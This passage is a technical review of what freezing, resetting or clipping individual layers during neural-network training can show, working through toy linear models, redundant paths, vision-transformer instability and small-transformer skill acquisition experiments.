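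In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), the representations in the layers nearest the output lost the most dimensions in all 32 combinations of task and model size. Even this consistent pattern doesn't by itself show that freezing those layers would delay the transition the most.

### A gradual change in place of an abrupt one

In the two-weight model, freezing a also changes the shape of the curve. The rate 0.01(1 − u) is highest at the start and then falls, so there is no plateau or sudden rise. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) found the same contrast between deep linear networks, which learn in S-curves, and shallow ones, which approach the answer exponentially. Freezing one layer of a two-layer network makes it learn like a shallow one.

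If freezing a layer makes an abrupt change gradual, this suggests the abruptness came from layers changing together, including the one that was frozen. That layer may itself change gradually in normal training. Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the induction circuit during training and identified three subcircuits that each evolve smoothly. The interaction between them may produce the sudden change.

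However, the choice of measurement can create or hide the effect. If the two-weight network's answer counts as correct once the product exceeds 0.5, accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 68.3, although the product has been rising slowly all along. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* reports a similar gap. At checkpoints where the models got fewer than half of the answers right, a probe (a small classifier trained on their internal vectors) could already extract the correct token. Averaging can instead make an abrupt transition look gradual if a freeze causes it to happen at different steps in different runs.

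### The same function with different weights

If training starts from a = 1 and b = 0.01 instead, the product is still 0.01, so the network computes the same function with the same loss. The gradient is 0.99 in size on b and 0.0099 on a. The curvature is 1 for b and 0.0001 for a. So b now clearly stands out on both measurements.

| Start | Nothing frozen | a frozen | b frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | 2.30 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
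| a = 1, b = 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 6,831 |

The table gives the time at which the product reaches 0.5. From the unequal start, freezing b makes this time more than ten thousand times longer, while freezing a barely increases it. This clearly localizes the transition to b, because b must keep learning for the transition to happen on time, b's learning alone is enough, and both earlier measurements also pointed to b.

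But it does not follow that the function ends up in b. With nothing frozen, training finishes at about a = 1.27 and b = 0.79, and setting either weight to zero would make the output zero. The first layer hardly needed to change because it already had a usable value.

The unequal network is the equal one with a multiplied by ten and b divided by ten. Rescaling in the other direction would make a the layer that is flagged and cannot be frozen. The result of freezing therefore depends on the scale of the weights, as gradients and curvature do. Training doesn't remove the imbalance, because gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, as Saxe and colleagues showed. *Get rich quick* (2024) derives exactly how differences between layers in starting scale and learning rate determine how much a network's features change. A freezing result thus applies to a particular initialization as well as a particular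 architecture.

The unequal start also has no plateau. The product rises immediately, at an initial rate of 0.99, and then slows down. According to *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), two-layer linear networks learn in an S-curve when their layers are balanced and approach exponential learning at the opposite extreme. In this example, the measurements therefore agree with the freeze only when there is no transition to explain, and they single out neither weight when there is one.

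### Relocation to a second path

Most transformers can produce the same output by more than one route. We can represent this by adding two weights, c and d, so that the network computes ab + cd and the loss is ½(1 − ab − cd)². With a = b = 0.1 as before and c = d = 0.05, the ab path starts with four times the output of the cd path. Gradient flow preserves this ratio, so the ab path ends up supplying 80% of the output.

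| Frozen | Time at which the output reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.18 |
| a and b | 3.01 |
| c and d | 2.30 |
| a only | 3.01 |
| a and c | 54.4 |

When the ab path is frozen, the transition still happens in the cd path, but at t = 3.01, 38% later than in the control run. Learning in either path alone is therefore enough for a transition, although the function normally ends up mostly in ab.

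When ab was the only path, freezing a alone delayed the transition thirtyfold. With more than one path, freezing a has the same small effect as freezing all of ab. Freezing one weight in each path restores the large delay. A researcher who froze one layer at a time would see only small delays and might well conclude that no layer has to learn.

The philosopher John Mackie described causes like a as INUS conditions, meaning that each is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Growth in a is useless without growth in b, and the two together are enough, but growth in c and d could also be enough. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call components of a trained model that are needed together an AND gate, and components that can replace each other an OR gate. They proved that corrupting components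 of a working model finds all the members of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, and that restoring components in a corrupted model does the reverse. By analogy, freezing one part at a time should find parts that must learn together but miss parts that can replace each other. Letting only one part learn at a time should find those substitutes.

A short delay before relocation doesn't mean that the substitute was nearly ready. The substitute grows exponentially from a small start, so the delay depends only on the logarithm of its starting size. If c and d start at 0.001, the cd path's initial output is ten thousand times smaller than ab's and would contribute practically nothing in a control run. With ab frozen, the transition still happens in cd, at t = 6.96, three times as late as in the control.

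Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, ran this kind of experiment on real, though linear, networks. Each network had two parallel four-layer pathways with 100 units per layer. They temporarily froze one pathway, which they chose without measuring gradients or curvature. When they froze it for the first 150 epochs, the other pathway learned every feature of the task, and the frozen pathway did not regain any after it was unfrozen. A freeze in the middle of training shifted only the features that the network had not yet learned. A freeze from epoch 750 to epoch 900 had a negligible effect.

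In another run, they froze one pathway for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed a single feature from the other. Once unfrozen, the first pathway learned only that feature. Relocation therefore depended on what the rest of the network had not learned by then. Attention heads can also take over from one another, but these pathways are simple enough that the researchers predicted the outcome from differential equations.

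The place where a function settles may not be permanent either. Under gradient flow, each feature in a deeper network should end up in a single pathway. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that these single-path solutions have high curvature and that sharing a feature between pathways reduces it. In the paper's experiments with large step sizes, one pathway dominated early, but oscillations at the edge of stability later spread the features across pathways again. A claim that a function has moved should therefore rest on measurements at several training steps. It also needs the same measurements from the control run, because a head that appears to take over may have been performing part of the function all along, as cd does in the example.

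### No effect

If the transition arrives on time despite the freeze, the simplest reading is that the layer did not need to learn anything more. This does not show that the layer plays no part. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes the same ambiguity after brain lesions, where an animal may recover either because the damaged area was never involved or because another area has compensated.

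The layer may also have made the changes the transition requires before the freeze. In the one-path model with equal weights, freezing a when the product has reached 0.4 moves the crossing of 0.5 from t = 2.30 to t = 2.55. This 11% delay could easily be missed in a real experiment, even though the earlier growth of a was necessary for the crossing. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the delay before grokking varies by about 20% between runs with identical settings.

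Redundancy is harder to rule out because the usual test for a cause fails when there is redundancy. In David Lewis's counterfactual theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the related case of preemption, one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle a moment later. Preemption was one reason Lewis revised his theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. In the later version, as Mueller describes it, a cause can influence whether, when or how something happens. By that standard the ab path is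 a cause of the transition, even though the transition would have happened without it, because freezing the path changes when the transition happens.

Testing every combination of parts would expose all redundancy, but a twelve-layer model has 66 pairs and 4,095 possible sets of layers. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component to the set at a time.

It is unclear how often redundancy hides a cause completely. Mueller observes that the effects of several causes in a neural network usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect, and he knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup components in trained models compensate only in part. In one study, they restored about 70% of the lost effect. After an early freeze, however, the substitute has time to improve during training,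 so it could compensate more fully than backup components do in a finished model.

### Failure

Every run in which the transition never comes is censored, meaning that the run alone can't rule out a later transition, so the result is weaker than it may seem. If the two-weight experiment with a frozen at 0.1 had stopped at t = 10, the product would have been 0.10 and the researcher would have recorded a failure, although the transition was only late. A real failure occurs if a is clamped to zero, because b then receives no gradient and the product stays at zero forever. A failure therefore shows only that the network could not make the transition within that many steps without something the intervention removed.

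A transition may fail to appear by chance rather than because of the intervention. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) models the end of a plateau as a random escape over a barrier, driven by gradient noise. In this model, the logarithm of the average waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If the chance of escape is the same at every step, a run without any intervention that lasts twice the average waiting time has a 14% chance of showing no transition. The chance that three independent runs of that length all show none is about 0.2%, so three failures out of three would be much harder to attribute to chance.

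The intervention may also have removed more than its target. Truong and colleagues intervened on whole transformers as soon as the models had memorized their training data. In some runs they held the overall size of the weights constant, and in others they switched off weight decay. None of these six runs grokked, while all three control runs did. If the interventions had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 84 chance of all three successes falling in the control group.

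Truong and colleagues conclude that the weights must shrink before the network can generalize. But both interventions also kept the weights from turning more than about 12 degrees, whereas grokking usually came at about 47 degrees. The network may therefore have failed to generalize because its weights didn't shrink, because they didn't turn far enough, or both, and the researchers' theory requires both changes.

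Their result also matters for experiments that freeze a single layer. In their main setting, the squared length of the weight vector settled after grokking at about 4% of its value at memorization. If a frozen layer's squared length is already above that level, the total can't fall to it, whatever the layer computes. So if grokking depends on the total size of the weights, freezing any large layer could prevent it. A control whose frozen weights have a similar squared length would test this, but one that matches only the number of weights might not.

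### An earlier transition

Under gradient flow, freezing a layer always slows the fall in loss at first. If the transition still comes earlier than in the unfrozen run, the layer's learning must have slowed something else later in that run. This can happen when two paths compete to fit the same data. Each path reduces the other's gradient by reducing the remaining error, which both gradients contain.

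The two-path example contains such an effect, though it isn't visible in the loss. The output of the cd path reaches 0.1 at t = 2.18 in the control run and at t = 1.92 with ab frozen. A researcher would therefore report an advance if they tracked the cd path but a delay if they tracked the total output, so researchers should choose the measure before running the experiment.

In a real run, freezing a layer can also make a transition happen earlier through side effects on gradient clipping and stability. So the lower loss that Lan and colleagues got by freezing an image classifier's last layer doesn't show that this layer was competing with others for the same function. If freezing unflagged layers makes the transition happen just as early, a general change in optimization is the better explanation.

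### Recovery after a reset

Resetting a layer shows how much of what the network has learned survives outside that layer. Suppose the one-path network has finished training at a = b = 1, and we return a to its initial value, 0.1. The product falls to 0.1 and takes a time of 0.50 to climb back to 0.5, compared with 2.30 to reach 0.5 in the original run. The recovery is faster partly because the product restarts from 0.1 instead of 0.01. The original run took 1.10 to get from 0.1 to 0.5, so over the same range the recovery is a little more than twice as fast.

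The remaining advantage comes from b, which kept its learned value and so makes the gradient on a large enough to avoid a plateau. The network ends near a = 0.79 and b = 1.27 rather than at its old weights, so b has made up part of the difference. Fast recovery supports the claim that the rest of the network retained something useful, but it doesn't show that the reset layer was unimportant when the network first learned. Recovery would have taken the same time if b had been reset instead, and the full 2.30 if both weights had been reset.

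In a large network it is harder to tell what has survived and where. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, studied this in speech-recognition models with 109 million weights. Instead of resetting a layer, they made a model forget German by training it on German and then only on French, until its accuracy on German was close to what guessing from the preceding text would give. When they trained it on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had previously learned only French. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English before French, so most of the advantage came from the earlier exposure to German.

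To find out which layers were responsible for the advantage, they exchanged groups of layers between these models and the French-only ones. Exchanging the first four of the twelve encoder layers, which process the sound, narrowed the gap the most. The experiment involved no abrupt transition, but both comparisons would also work for a reset. Comparing the reset network with one that never learned the function would show whether anything survived, and comparing it with networks whose layers had been exchanged would show which layers held what survived.

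### Outcomes and permitted conclusions

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Transition fails | Within this number of steps, the network needed something that the intervention removed | A long delay, chance, or a side effect such as weights that can no longer shrink |
| Transition comes later | Learning in this layer, from the step of the freeze onward, speeds up the transition | Whether freezing other layers does the same; whether the layer acts directly or by slowing others |
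| Transition comes earlier | Updating this layer was holding the transition back | Competition between parts, larger steps elsewhere, or better stability |
| Function forms elsewhere | This part is not necessary for the function, and another can supply it | Whether the other part was already contributing in the control run; whether the new location lasts |
| Change becomes gradual | The abruptness probably depended on this layer changing together with others | Effects of thresholds in the measure or of averaging over runs |
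| No effect | The layer did not need to learn any more after the freeze | Redundancy, learning before the freeze, or an effect smaller than the variation between runs |
| Transition on time with everything else frozen | This layer's learning is enough, given the current weights of the others | Whether another layer's learning would also be enough |
| Ability disappears when the layer is ablated after training | The finished network uses this layer | Whether the layer had to learn during the transition |
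| Fast recovery after a reset | The rest of the network kept something that speeds up relearning | Where it is stored; how much of the speed is a head start |

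## Does freezing the layer where gradients spike first prevent instability?

A training run can also change abruptly for the worse, when the loss jumps or accuracy collapses. In *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Chen, Xie and He (2021) noticed that gradients spiked in one layer before the others, and froze that layer. Training became smoother and the final accuracy rose. Their experiment is an early and clear example of using gradient spikes to choose which layer to freeze, but they did not conclude that the layer was the source of the problem.

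### The frozen patch projection

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Its first layer, the patch projection, is a single matrix that turns a patch's pixel values into a vector. Chen and colleagues trained ViTs without labels, mainly using a method called MoCo v3, which trains the network to produce similar vectors for two random crops of the same image and different vectors for crops of different images. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's output and measured how well it recognized the objects in ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs.

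Their standard run trained ViT-B/16, which has 86 million weights and patches of 16 by 16 pixels, for 100 epochs with AdamW and batches of 4,096 images. It reached 72.2% accuracy, which looked normal. They saw the instability only because they also estimated accuracy every few dozen steps, by checking whether images with similar vectors had the same label. The curve of these estimates had sudden dips. With batches of about 6,000 images, the dips were larger and the final accuracy fell to 69.7%, perhaps because each large dip partly restarted training.

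The dips coincided with gradient spikes. Chen and colleagues saw each spike first in the patch projection and later in the last layers. The delay was a couple of iterations according to their text and tens of iterations according to a figure caption. They therefore identified the patch projection by when its gradient spiked, not by how large the gradient was.

They froze the patch projection at its random initial values with a stop-gradient operation, which passes the layer's output forward but sends no gradient back. No trainable layer lies below the patch projection, so this did not cut off any other layer's gradient. The table shows accuracy at three learning rates, with some entries calculated from the gains they reported.

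| Base learning rate | Patch projection learns | Patch projection frozen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 70.4% | 70.8% | 0.4 |
| 0.0001 | 72.2% | 72.8% | 0.6 |
| 0.00015 | 71.7% | 73.4% | 1.7 |

Repeating a run usually changed the accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the gain at the highest learning rate is well above the variation between runs. Freezing the layer also changed which learning rate worked best. The highest rate did worse than the middle one when the layer was free to learn, but better than the middle one when it was frozen.

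Freezing the layer also improved accuracy with three other self-supervised methods. The gain was 0.8 points with SimCLR and 1.3 points with BYOL. With SwAV, instability made the loss diverge, but freezing the layer allowed a higher learning rate, and accuracy at the largest stable rate rose from 65.8% to 66.4%.

The network could work without a trained patch projection because a random one loses little information. A patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, and the layer maps them to a vector of length 768. A random square matrix is almost always invertible, so the later layers still receive all the information in the patch.

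### Clipping and normalizing the same layer

Chen and colleagues also tried clipping the gradient of the patch projection, which helped only if the threshold was small enough. They describe freezing as the extreme case of clipping. With plain gradient descent, a layer whose gradient is clipped to length c moves by at most ηc per step, so its updates approach zero as c does.

Their optimizer, AdamW, complicates the comparison because it divides out the gradient's usual size. If clipping shortens every gradient to the same length, the layer keeps moving at almost its normal speed until the clipping threshold c is so small that the constant ε dominates the division. Well before c gets that small, clipping already cuts spikes to the length of ordinary gradients. Tight clipping helped, which hints that the harm came from sudden large updates to the layer rather than from the layer learning at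 all.

Normalizing the layer did not help, either with batch normalization, which rescales the layer's outputs using their average and spread over the batch, or with weight normalization, which learns the length and direction of each weight vector separately. The paper doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that both methods control the layer's scale but leave it free to learn, so it still receives gradients from the layers above.

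### Why the first layer to spike may not be the source

Chen and colleagues report no run in which they froze a different layer for comparison. By the interlacing argument, freezing any layer can make training more stable, so their result does not show that the patch projection was special. Training could still become unstable with the patch projection frozen if the learning rate was too high. They thought that the problem "concerns all layers" and that the patch projection was merely easier to handle separately. They add that a researcher who had worked on the original ViT had seen the same behavior in a convolutional network trained with labels.

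The timing of the spikes is also compatible with a cause spread across the whole network. The gradient that reaches the patch projection has passed back through all twelve transformer layers, and each can amplify it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the amplification in every layer grows by 1% per training step. The gradient at the patch projection then doubles after six steps (1.01^(12×6) ≈ 2), while the gradient at a point with only one layer above it takes 70 steps to double. The gradient would therefore spike at the patch projection dozens of steps before it spiked near the output, even though all twelve layers had changed equally.

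If the layers shrink the gradient as it passes backward, instead of amplifying it, the gradient is smallest in the first layers. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) describes a Post-LN model that trained stably for 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0006 but collapsed within a few thousand steps at 0.0008. During the collapse, gradients became much smaller toward the first layers. Looking for the earliest spike in the first layer would have missed this failure.

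### Step sizes that are out of date

Later research on a similar instability attributed it more to the optimizer. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) studied vision transformers trained to match images with captions, and traced loss spikes to a lag in v, Adam's average of squared gradients. The same lag can make a layer's steps too large after a reset. Lowering β₂ shortens it. When the gradient rises tenfold, the steps peak at 1.6 times their usual size with β₂ at 0.98, compared with five times at 0.999.

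To detect this, the researchers computed

RMS = √(average of g²/v)

over the weights of one layer. It is close to 1 when v is up to date. They counted 30 loss spikes, and 28 of them came one to eight steps after the RMS of the patch projection had spiked. (Their separate counts for two model sizes, 14 of 15 and 13 of 15, add up to 27.) They put the probability of a loss spike falling in such a window by chance at about 1%. When they repeated part of the analysis on a randomly chosen attention layer in the middle of the network, none of the loss spikes followed an RMS spike.

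This comparison is better evidence that the patch projection plays a special role than the order in which the gradients spiked, because it includes a layer that wasn't flagged, but it is still only an observation. The interventions in the same paper did not freeze any layers. Lowering β₂ removed the spikes, and so did dividing each layer's learning rate by its RMS whenever the RMS exceeded 1. The second change cuts the learning rate of a layer with an RMS of 5 to a fifth for that step, which amounts to a brief partial freeze. Both changes applied to every layer, so neither isolates the effect of the patch projection.

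*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) also links loss spikes to v. It found that √v at the moment of a spike was roughly proportional to the learning rate η, as expected if a spike begins when η/√v becomes too large for the curvature.

Freezing the first layer did not always help in later work. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) trained vision transformers with several kinds of image crops at once, and freezing that layer lowered accuracy. Reducing β₂ from 0.999 to 0.98 and clipping gradients at 0.5 avoided the spikes and gave higher final accuracy than the unstable baseline. A random patch projection that is good enough for one training task may be too restrictive for another.

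*Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (Tian and Paquette, 2026) also treats spikes as starting in particular layers, but does not single out the first layer. It models each layer as a linear regression with a quadratic loss. With β₂ close to 1, the simulation correctly predicted spiky behavior in a transformer language model from one of its checkpoints. The paper's measurements suggest that the spikes come from gradient noise within some of the layers, acting through the curvature.

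To calculate how much a change in one layer affected the loss, the method holds the other layers at their checkpoint values, but every layer keeps learning in the actual run. The method can therefore attribute a spike to a layer without disturbing training, but it cannot show that freezing that layer would have prevented the spike.

They also found that two runs with the same data in the same order but different initial weights spiked at different steps. A single run with a frozen layer may therefore show no spike just by chance.

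### The same flag in language models

*GLM-130B* (2022) found a similar warning sign in a language model with 130 billion weights. Training usually collapsed a few steps after the gradient norm spiked, and the embedding layer usually caused the spike. Early in training, that layer's gradient norm was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers.

The developers knew of the frozen patch projection but could not copy it, because a language model has to learn its embeddings. (In Bogoychev's experiment, freezing them more than tripled the perplexity.) They shrank the gradient instead, by replacing the embedding E with

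0.1·E + 0.9·stopgrad(E).

The output is the same, but only a tenth of the gradient reaches the weights. This removed most of the spikes. The final run diverged three times late in training, and shrinking the gradient further helped with this.

Cutting the embedding's gradient by 90% probably doesn't freeze it by 90%, because under Adam the embedding should keep moving at nearly its old speed. But the cut does change how clipping affects the other layers. Suppose the embedding's gradient has length 10, all the others together have length 1, and the clipping threshold is 1, as it was for GLM-130B. Clipping then shrinks every gradient to about 10% of its length. If the embedding's gradient is first reduced to length 1, clipping leaves the other layers' gradients at about 71% of their length. Smaller gradients may also have helped because the model trained in 16-bit arithmetic, in which large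 gradients can overflow.

*Spike No More* (2023) later tested this remedy, under the name Embed Detach, in smaller language models, and the loss and gradients still spiked. Scaling up the embeddings or normalizing them prevented the spikes. Language models often start with very small embedding vectors. A normalization step divides by the size of its input, so the gradient passing back through it grows as that input shrinks. A large gradient in the embedding may therefore result from the small size of the layer's output, which neither freezing the layer nor shrinking its gradient corrects.

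### A second instability behind the first

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, repeated the patch-projection freeze with SimCLR, using ten runs per method, and found that it again helped. In longer training, over 300 epochs, the best run reached 74.4% with the freeze and 72.4% without it. The freeze controlled the gradients in the early layers, as Chen and colleagues had intended, but did so less well when the learning rate rose to its peak over 10 epochs instead of 40.

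But some of the frozen runs still became unstable in another way. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. If a token attends to others in proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. For the 197 tokens in ViT-B/16, the entropy is 5.28 when attention is spread evenly and zero when it all goes to one token. In the unstable runs, the query and key weights of the first attention layer grew, its attention entropy fell toward zero, and accuracy dropped. Zhai and colleagues call this entropy collapse. It also happened in runs without the freeze, so the freeze did not cause it.

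Freezing the patch projection does not limit the query and key weights. Zhai and colleagues proved that as the largest singular value of the product of these weights grows (the largest factor by which the product can stretch a vector), the lowest possible attention entropy falls exponentially. They therefore divided every weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplied it by a single learned number. This controlled both the early gradient spikes and the attention entropy. Combined with the usual normalization, the method reached 74.5% in its best run, almost the same as freezing the patch projection, but its results varied much less between runs.

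To test whether low attention entropy can cause instability, they abruptly multiplied all attention scores by ten in a ViT trained with labels. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy fell almost to zero, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeded the stability limit, and training became unstable. After the same change at epoch 50, the network recovered, though with lower accuracy. Forcing attention to concentrate can therefore destabilize training, but this leaves open whether concentration also causes the instability that arises naturally.

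*Taming Curvature* (2026) offers further evidence that the instability involves the whole stack. At the same high learning rate, an 8-layer language model trained stably while 16-layer and 32-layer models diverged. The researchers then chose half the layers, without using gradient measurements, and held them at zero until the learning rate had peaked, so that they passed their input on unchanged. They released these layers in four groups, 500 steps apart. With this schedule, a 16-layer model trained to a perplexity of 25.0 on a dataset where the standard version had diverged.

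### Preventing a spike and blocking an ability

The network did better when the patch-projection layer stayed random, so training that layer was unnecessary. Freezing it removed a source of disturbance, or at least a route by which the disturbance spread. By contrast, if freezing a layer blocks an ability, the layer's learning may have been necessary for that ability.

When one layer cannot provide an ability that lowers the loss, gradient descent pushes the other layers to provide it. A gradient spike does not lower the loss, so training does not push other layers to reproduce it. Entropy collapse in a network with a frozen patch projection is therefore a separate failure rather than the original one moved to another layer.

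Experiments on instability also need different controls from experiments on abilities. When an ability fails to appear after a freeze, the freeze may have damaged training in general. The higher accuracy with a frozen patch projection rules out that explanation, but freezing any other layer might have calmed training just as much. A query matrix would have been an easy matched control to freeze, since the one in each attention layer of ViT-B/16 is 768 × 768, the same size as the patch projection.

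## Does freezing the layers that change most delay what the model learns next?

Freezing the patch projection removed nothing the network needed. Two later experiments froze parts of small transformers and measured how long the models then took to learn particular skills. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Jayadev Billa found that the outputs of the layers nearest the model's output changed most early in training, and froze such layers to test them. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) froze every layer in turn at many different times, without first measuring which one changed most.

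### Representations that lose dimensions near the output

Billa trained six transformers, with between 405,000 and 151 million weights, on eight tasks at once. The tasks were copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing two numbers, adding, multiplying, computing remainders, and finding the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones). Each task had three levels of difficulty, and the training data drew equally on all 24 combinations. A task counted as learned at the first of three consecutive checkpoints where the model got at least half of 1,000 test examples right.

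To follow the layers' outputs, Billa used RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively occupies. Take the vectors that a layer produces for 200 examples of one task and stack them as the rows of a matrix H. The singular values of H, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far the vectors extend in a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives proportions pᵢ, and

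RankMe(H) = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The exponent is an entropy, computed like attention entropy. If four singular values are equal and the rest are zero, RankMe is 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2. Multiplying all the vectors by the same number doesn't change RankMe, so it avoids one of the scale problems that affect gradients and curvature.

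In the first 200 to 1,000 steps, RankMe fell sharply for every task in every model, then recovered. The models learned the easy tasks around the time of this collapse and the three hard ones (addition, remainders and multiplication) well after it. The collapse was deepest near the output in all 32 combinations of task and model size that Billa compared, all in models with at least four layers. In a six-layer model learning remainders, RankMe at the low point was 10.4 after the first layer and 2.2 after the last, according to an earlier version of the paper.

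A low RankMe after the last layer is a questionable reason to single out that layer. The vectors there also contain what all the lower layers have added, so learning in those layers could explain part of the collapse. The last layer's position may also contribute, because the final vectors only have to select one of 41 characters. A model that has learned only which characters are common may therefore produce nearly the same final vector for every input.

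Billa also measured gradients and curvature, but not layer by layer. The largest Hessian eigenvalues were computed for each task's loss with respect to all the weights. Gradient effective rank, which applies the entropy formula to the gradients of 200 separate examples, also used all the weights. The rank of the gradient covariance used only the first 50,000 weights, which are about an eighth of the total in the smallest model and come mostly from the embedding and the early layers. None of these measurements could flag a particular layer, so this experiment uses only RankMe to do so.

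At every model size, RankMe reached its low point before the model learned each hard task. This is only weak evidence that the two are connected, because the collapse happened within roughly the first 1,000 steps of every run and so preceded anything the model learned later. A fall in rank also doesn't always come first. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracked a different measure of rank in 15 transformers and found that the steepest fall came on average 850 steps after the onset of grokking, and never before it.

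### Freezing one block for the first 1,000 steps

Billa froze layers, which the paper calls blocks, in the smallest model, which has two. One block stayed frozen for steps 0 to 1,000, when the collapse normally happens, and then trained with the rest of the model until step 100,000. This model was too shallow to be among the 32 combinations, but an earlier version of the paper reports that before the model had learned to multiply, a probe on its second block had improved by 21 percentage points and a probe on its first block by 6.

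The input block is a good control for the output block because both have the same shape and each holds nearly half of the model's weights. If later abilities depend mainly on what the output block learns early, freezing that block should delay them more than freezing the input block does. The table gives the step at which the model learned the hardest level of each task.

| Task | Nothing frozen | Output block frozen | Input block frozen |
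|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 800 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| Reversing | 700 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Comparing | 300 | 900 | 600 |
| Parity | 1,000 | 2,500 | 300 |
| Sorting | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| Addition | 19,500 | 33,500 | 11,500 |
| Remainders | 16,000 | 16,500 | 18,500 |
| Multiplication | never | 84,000 | never |

The results for three-digit addition fit the prediction well. Freezing the output block delayed learning by 14,000 steps, and freezing the input block brought it forward by 8,000. An earlier version of the paper suggested that the model learned faster because freezing the input block concentrates the gradient in the output block.

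But it is hard to explain how a 1,000-step freeze could cause a 14,000-step delay. The learning rate was still rising from zero during those steps, so the frozen block missed only about 1% of the learning rate summed over the whole run. Perhaps what a block learns very early strongly affects the rest of training. Or the step at which the model learns addition may vary a lot between runs, since each batch held 64 examples from 24 combinations of task and level, and so averaged fewer than three examples of three-digit addition.

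The other hard tasks don't fit the prediction. For remainders, freezing the input block caused the longer delay, 2,500 steps compared with 500. Billa saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps at that point in training, so 500 steps is the shortest delay the experiment could have detected.

The multiplication result is further from the prediction, because the model learned multiplication only when the output block had been frozen. According to the earlier version of the paper, the unfrozen model came close to 50% accuracy but didn't stay there. A small improvement could therefore have changed the entry from "never" to 84,000, so this row is weak evidence for or against the prediction.

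The easy tasks provide little evidence about delay. Freezing half the weights for the first 1,000 steps slowed copying and reversing by a few hundred steps, as expected, since an unfrozen model learns most of the easy tasks in that period. For two other tasks, the 50% threshold is too low to be informative. A model can get about half the parity examples right by always answering "even", and almost half the comparisons of three-digit numbers right by always answering "less". The parity times of 300, 1,000 and 2,500 steps may mostly reflect when guessing happened to clear the threshold.

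### Unfrozen runs that differ as much as frozen ones

The delay in learning addition depends heavily on which unfrozen run is the control. In Billa's freeze table, the unfrozen model learns addition at 19,500 steps, but in the main table the same model learns it at 7,500. The main table in an earlier version of the paper also had 19,500, so Billa probably retrained the unfrozen model after that version and compared the frozen runs with the old one.

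| Control run | Delay with output block frozen | Delay with input block frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 19,500 steps | +14,000 | −8,000 |
| 7,500 steps | +26,000 | +4,000 |

Compared with the faster control, freezing the input block delays addition instead of advancing it. The two unfrozen runs learned addition 12,000 steps apart, which is more than the supposed 8,000-step advance and nearly as much as the 14,000-step delay. Freezing the output block has the larger effect in both rows, but that ranking is based on only one run per frozen block, and either run could have been unusually fast or slow.

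Billa repeated the experiment with another random seed, and this time freezing either block made the model learn addition later. The earlier finding that freezing the input block made it learn addition sooner did not replicate, so the new run does not support the explanation based on that finding.

The six-layer model showed no consistent pattern either. Billa froze its last block, its first block, or its last two.

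| Task | Nothing frozen | Last block frozen | First block frozen | Last two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9,300 | 7,100 | 6,000 | 6,600 |
| Remainders | 9,200 | 7,800 | 7,500 | 7,800 |
| Multiplication | 50,000 | 49,500 | 45,500 | 56,000 |

In eight of these nine comparisons, the model learned the task sooner after a freeze than without one. Freezing may have helped, but the comparisons in each table row share one unfrozen run, so a single slow control could produce the same result. The one delay, to 56,000 steps for multiplication, may not be an effect of freezing either, because an unfrozen model of this size also takes 56,000 steps in the paper's main results.

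Billa concludes that the freezes do not establish that the layers with the deepest collapse drive what the model learns later. The freezes don't rule it out either. Freezing one block of six fixes only about a sixth of the weights, which Billa thought might be too mild an intervention at that depth. The frozen block also had 99,000 steps to catch up. And because a frozen block's output still changes with its input, the freeze may not have prevented the collapse. To test whether the collapse itself matters, a researcher would have to prevent it and confirm with RankMe that it did not occur.

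### Learning the structure of a cube

Saha and colleagues studied a model that learns a single puzzle in distinct stages, so it is easier to tell what a freeze delays. The puzzle comes from the existing Alchemy benchmark. Eight stones sit at the corners of an imaginary cube, and applying a potion to a stone turns it into the stone at the other end of an edge. The six potions form three opposite pairs, one for each axis of the cube. For example, if the yellow potion turns one stone into another, the orange potion turns it back.

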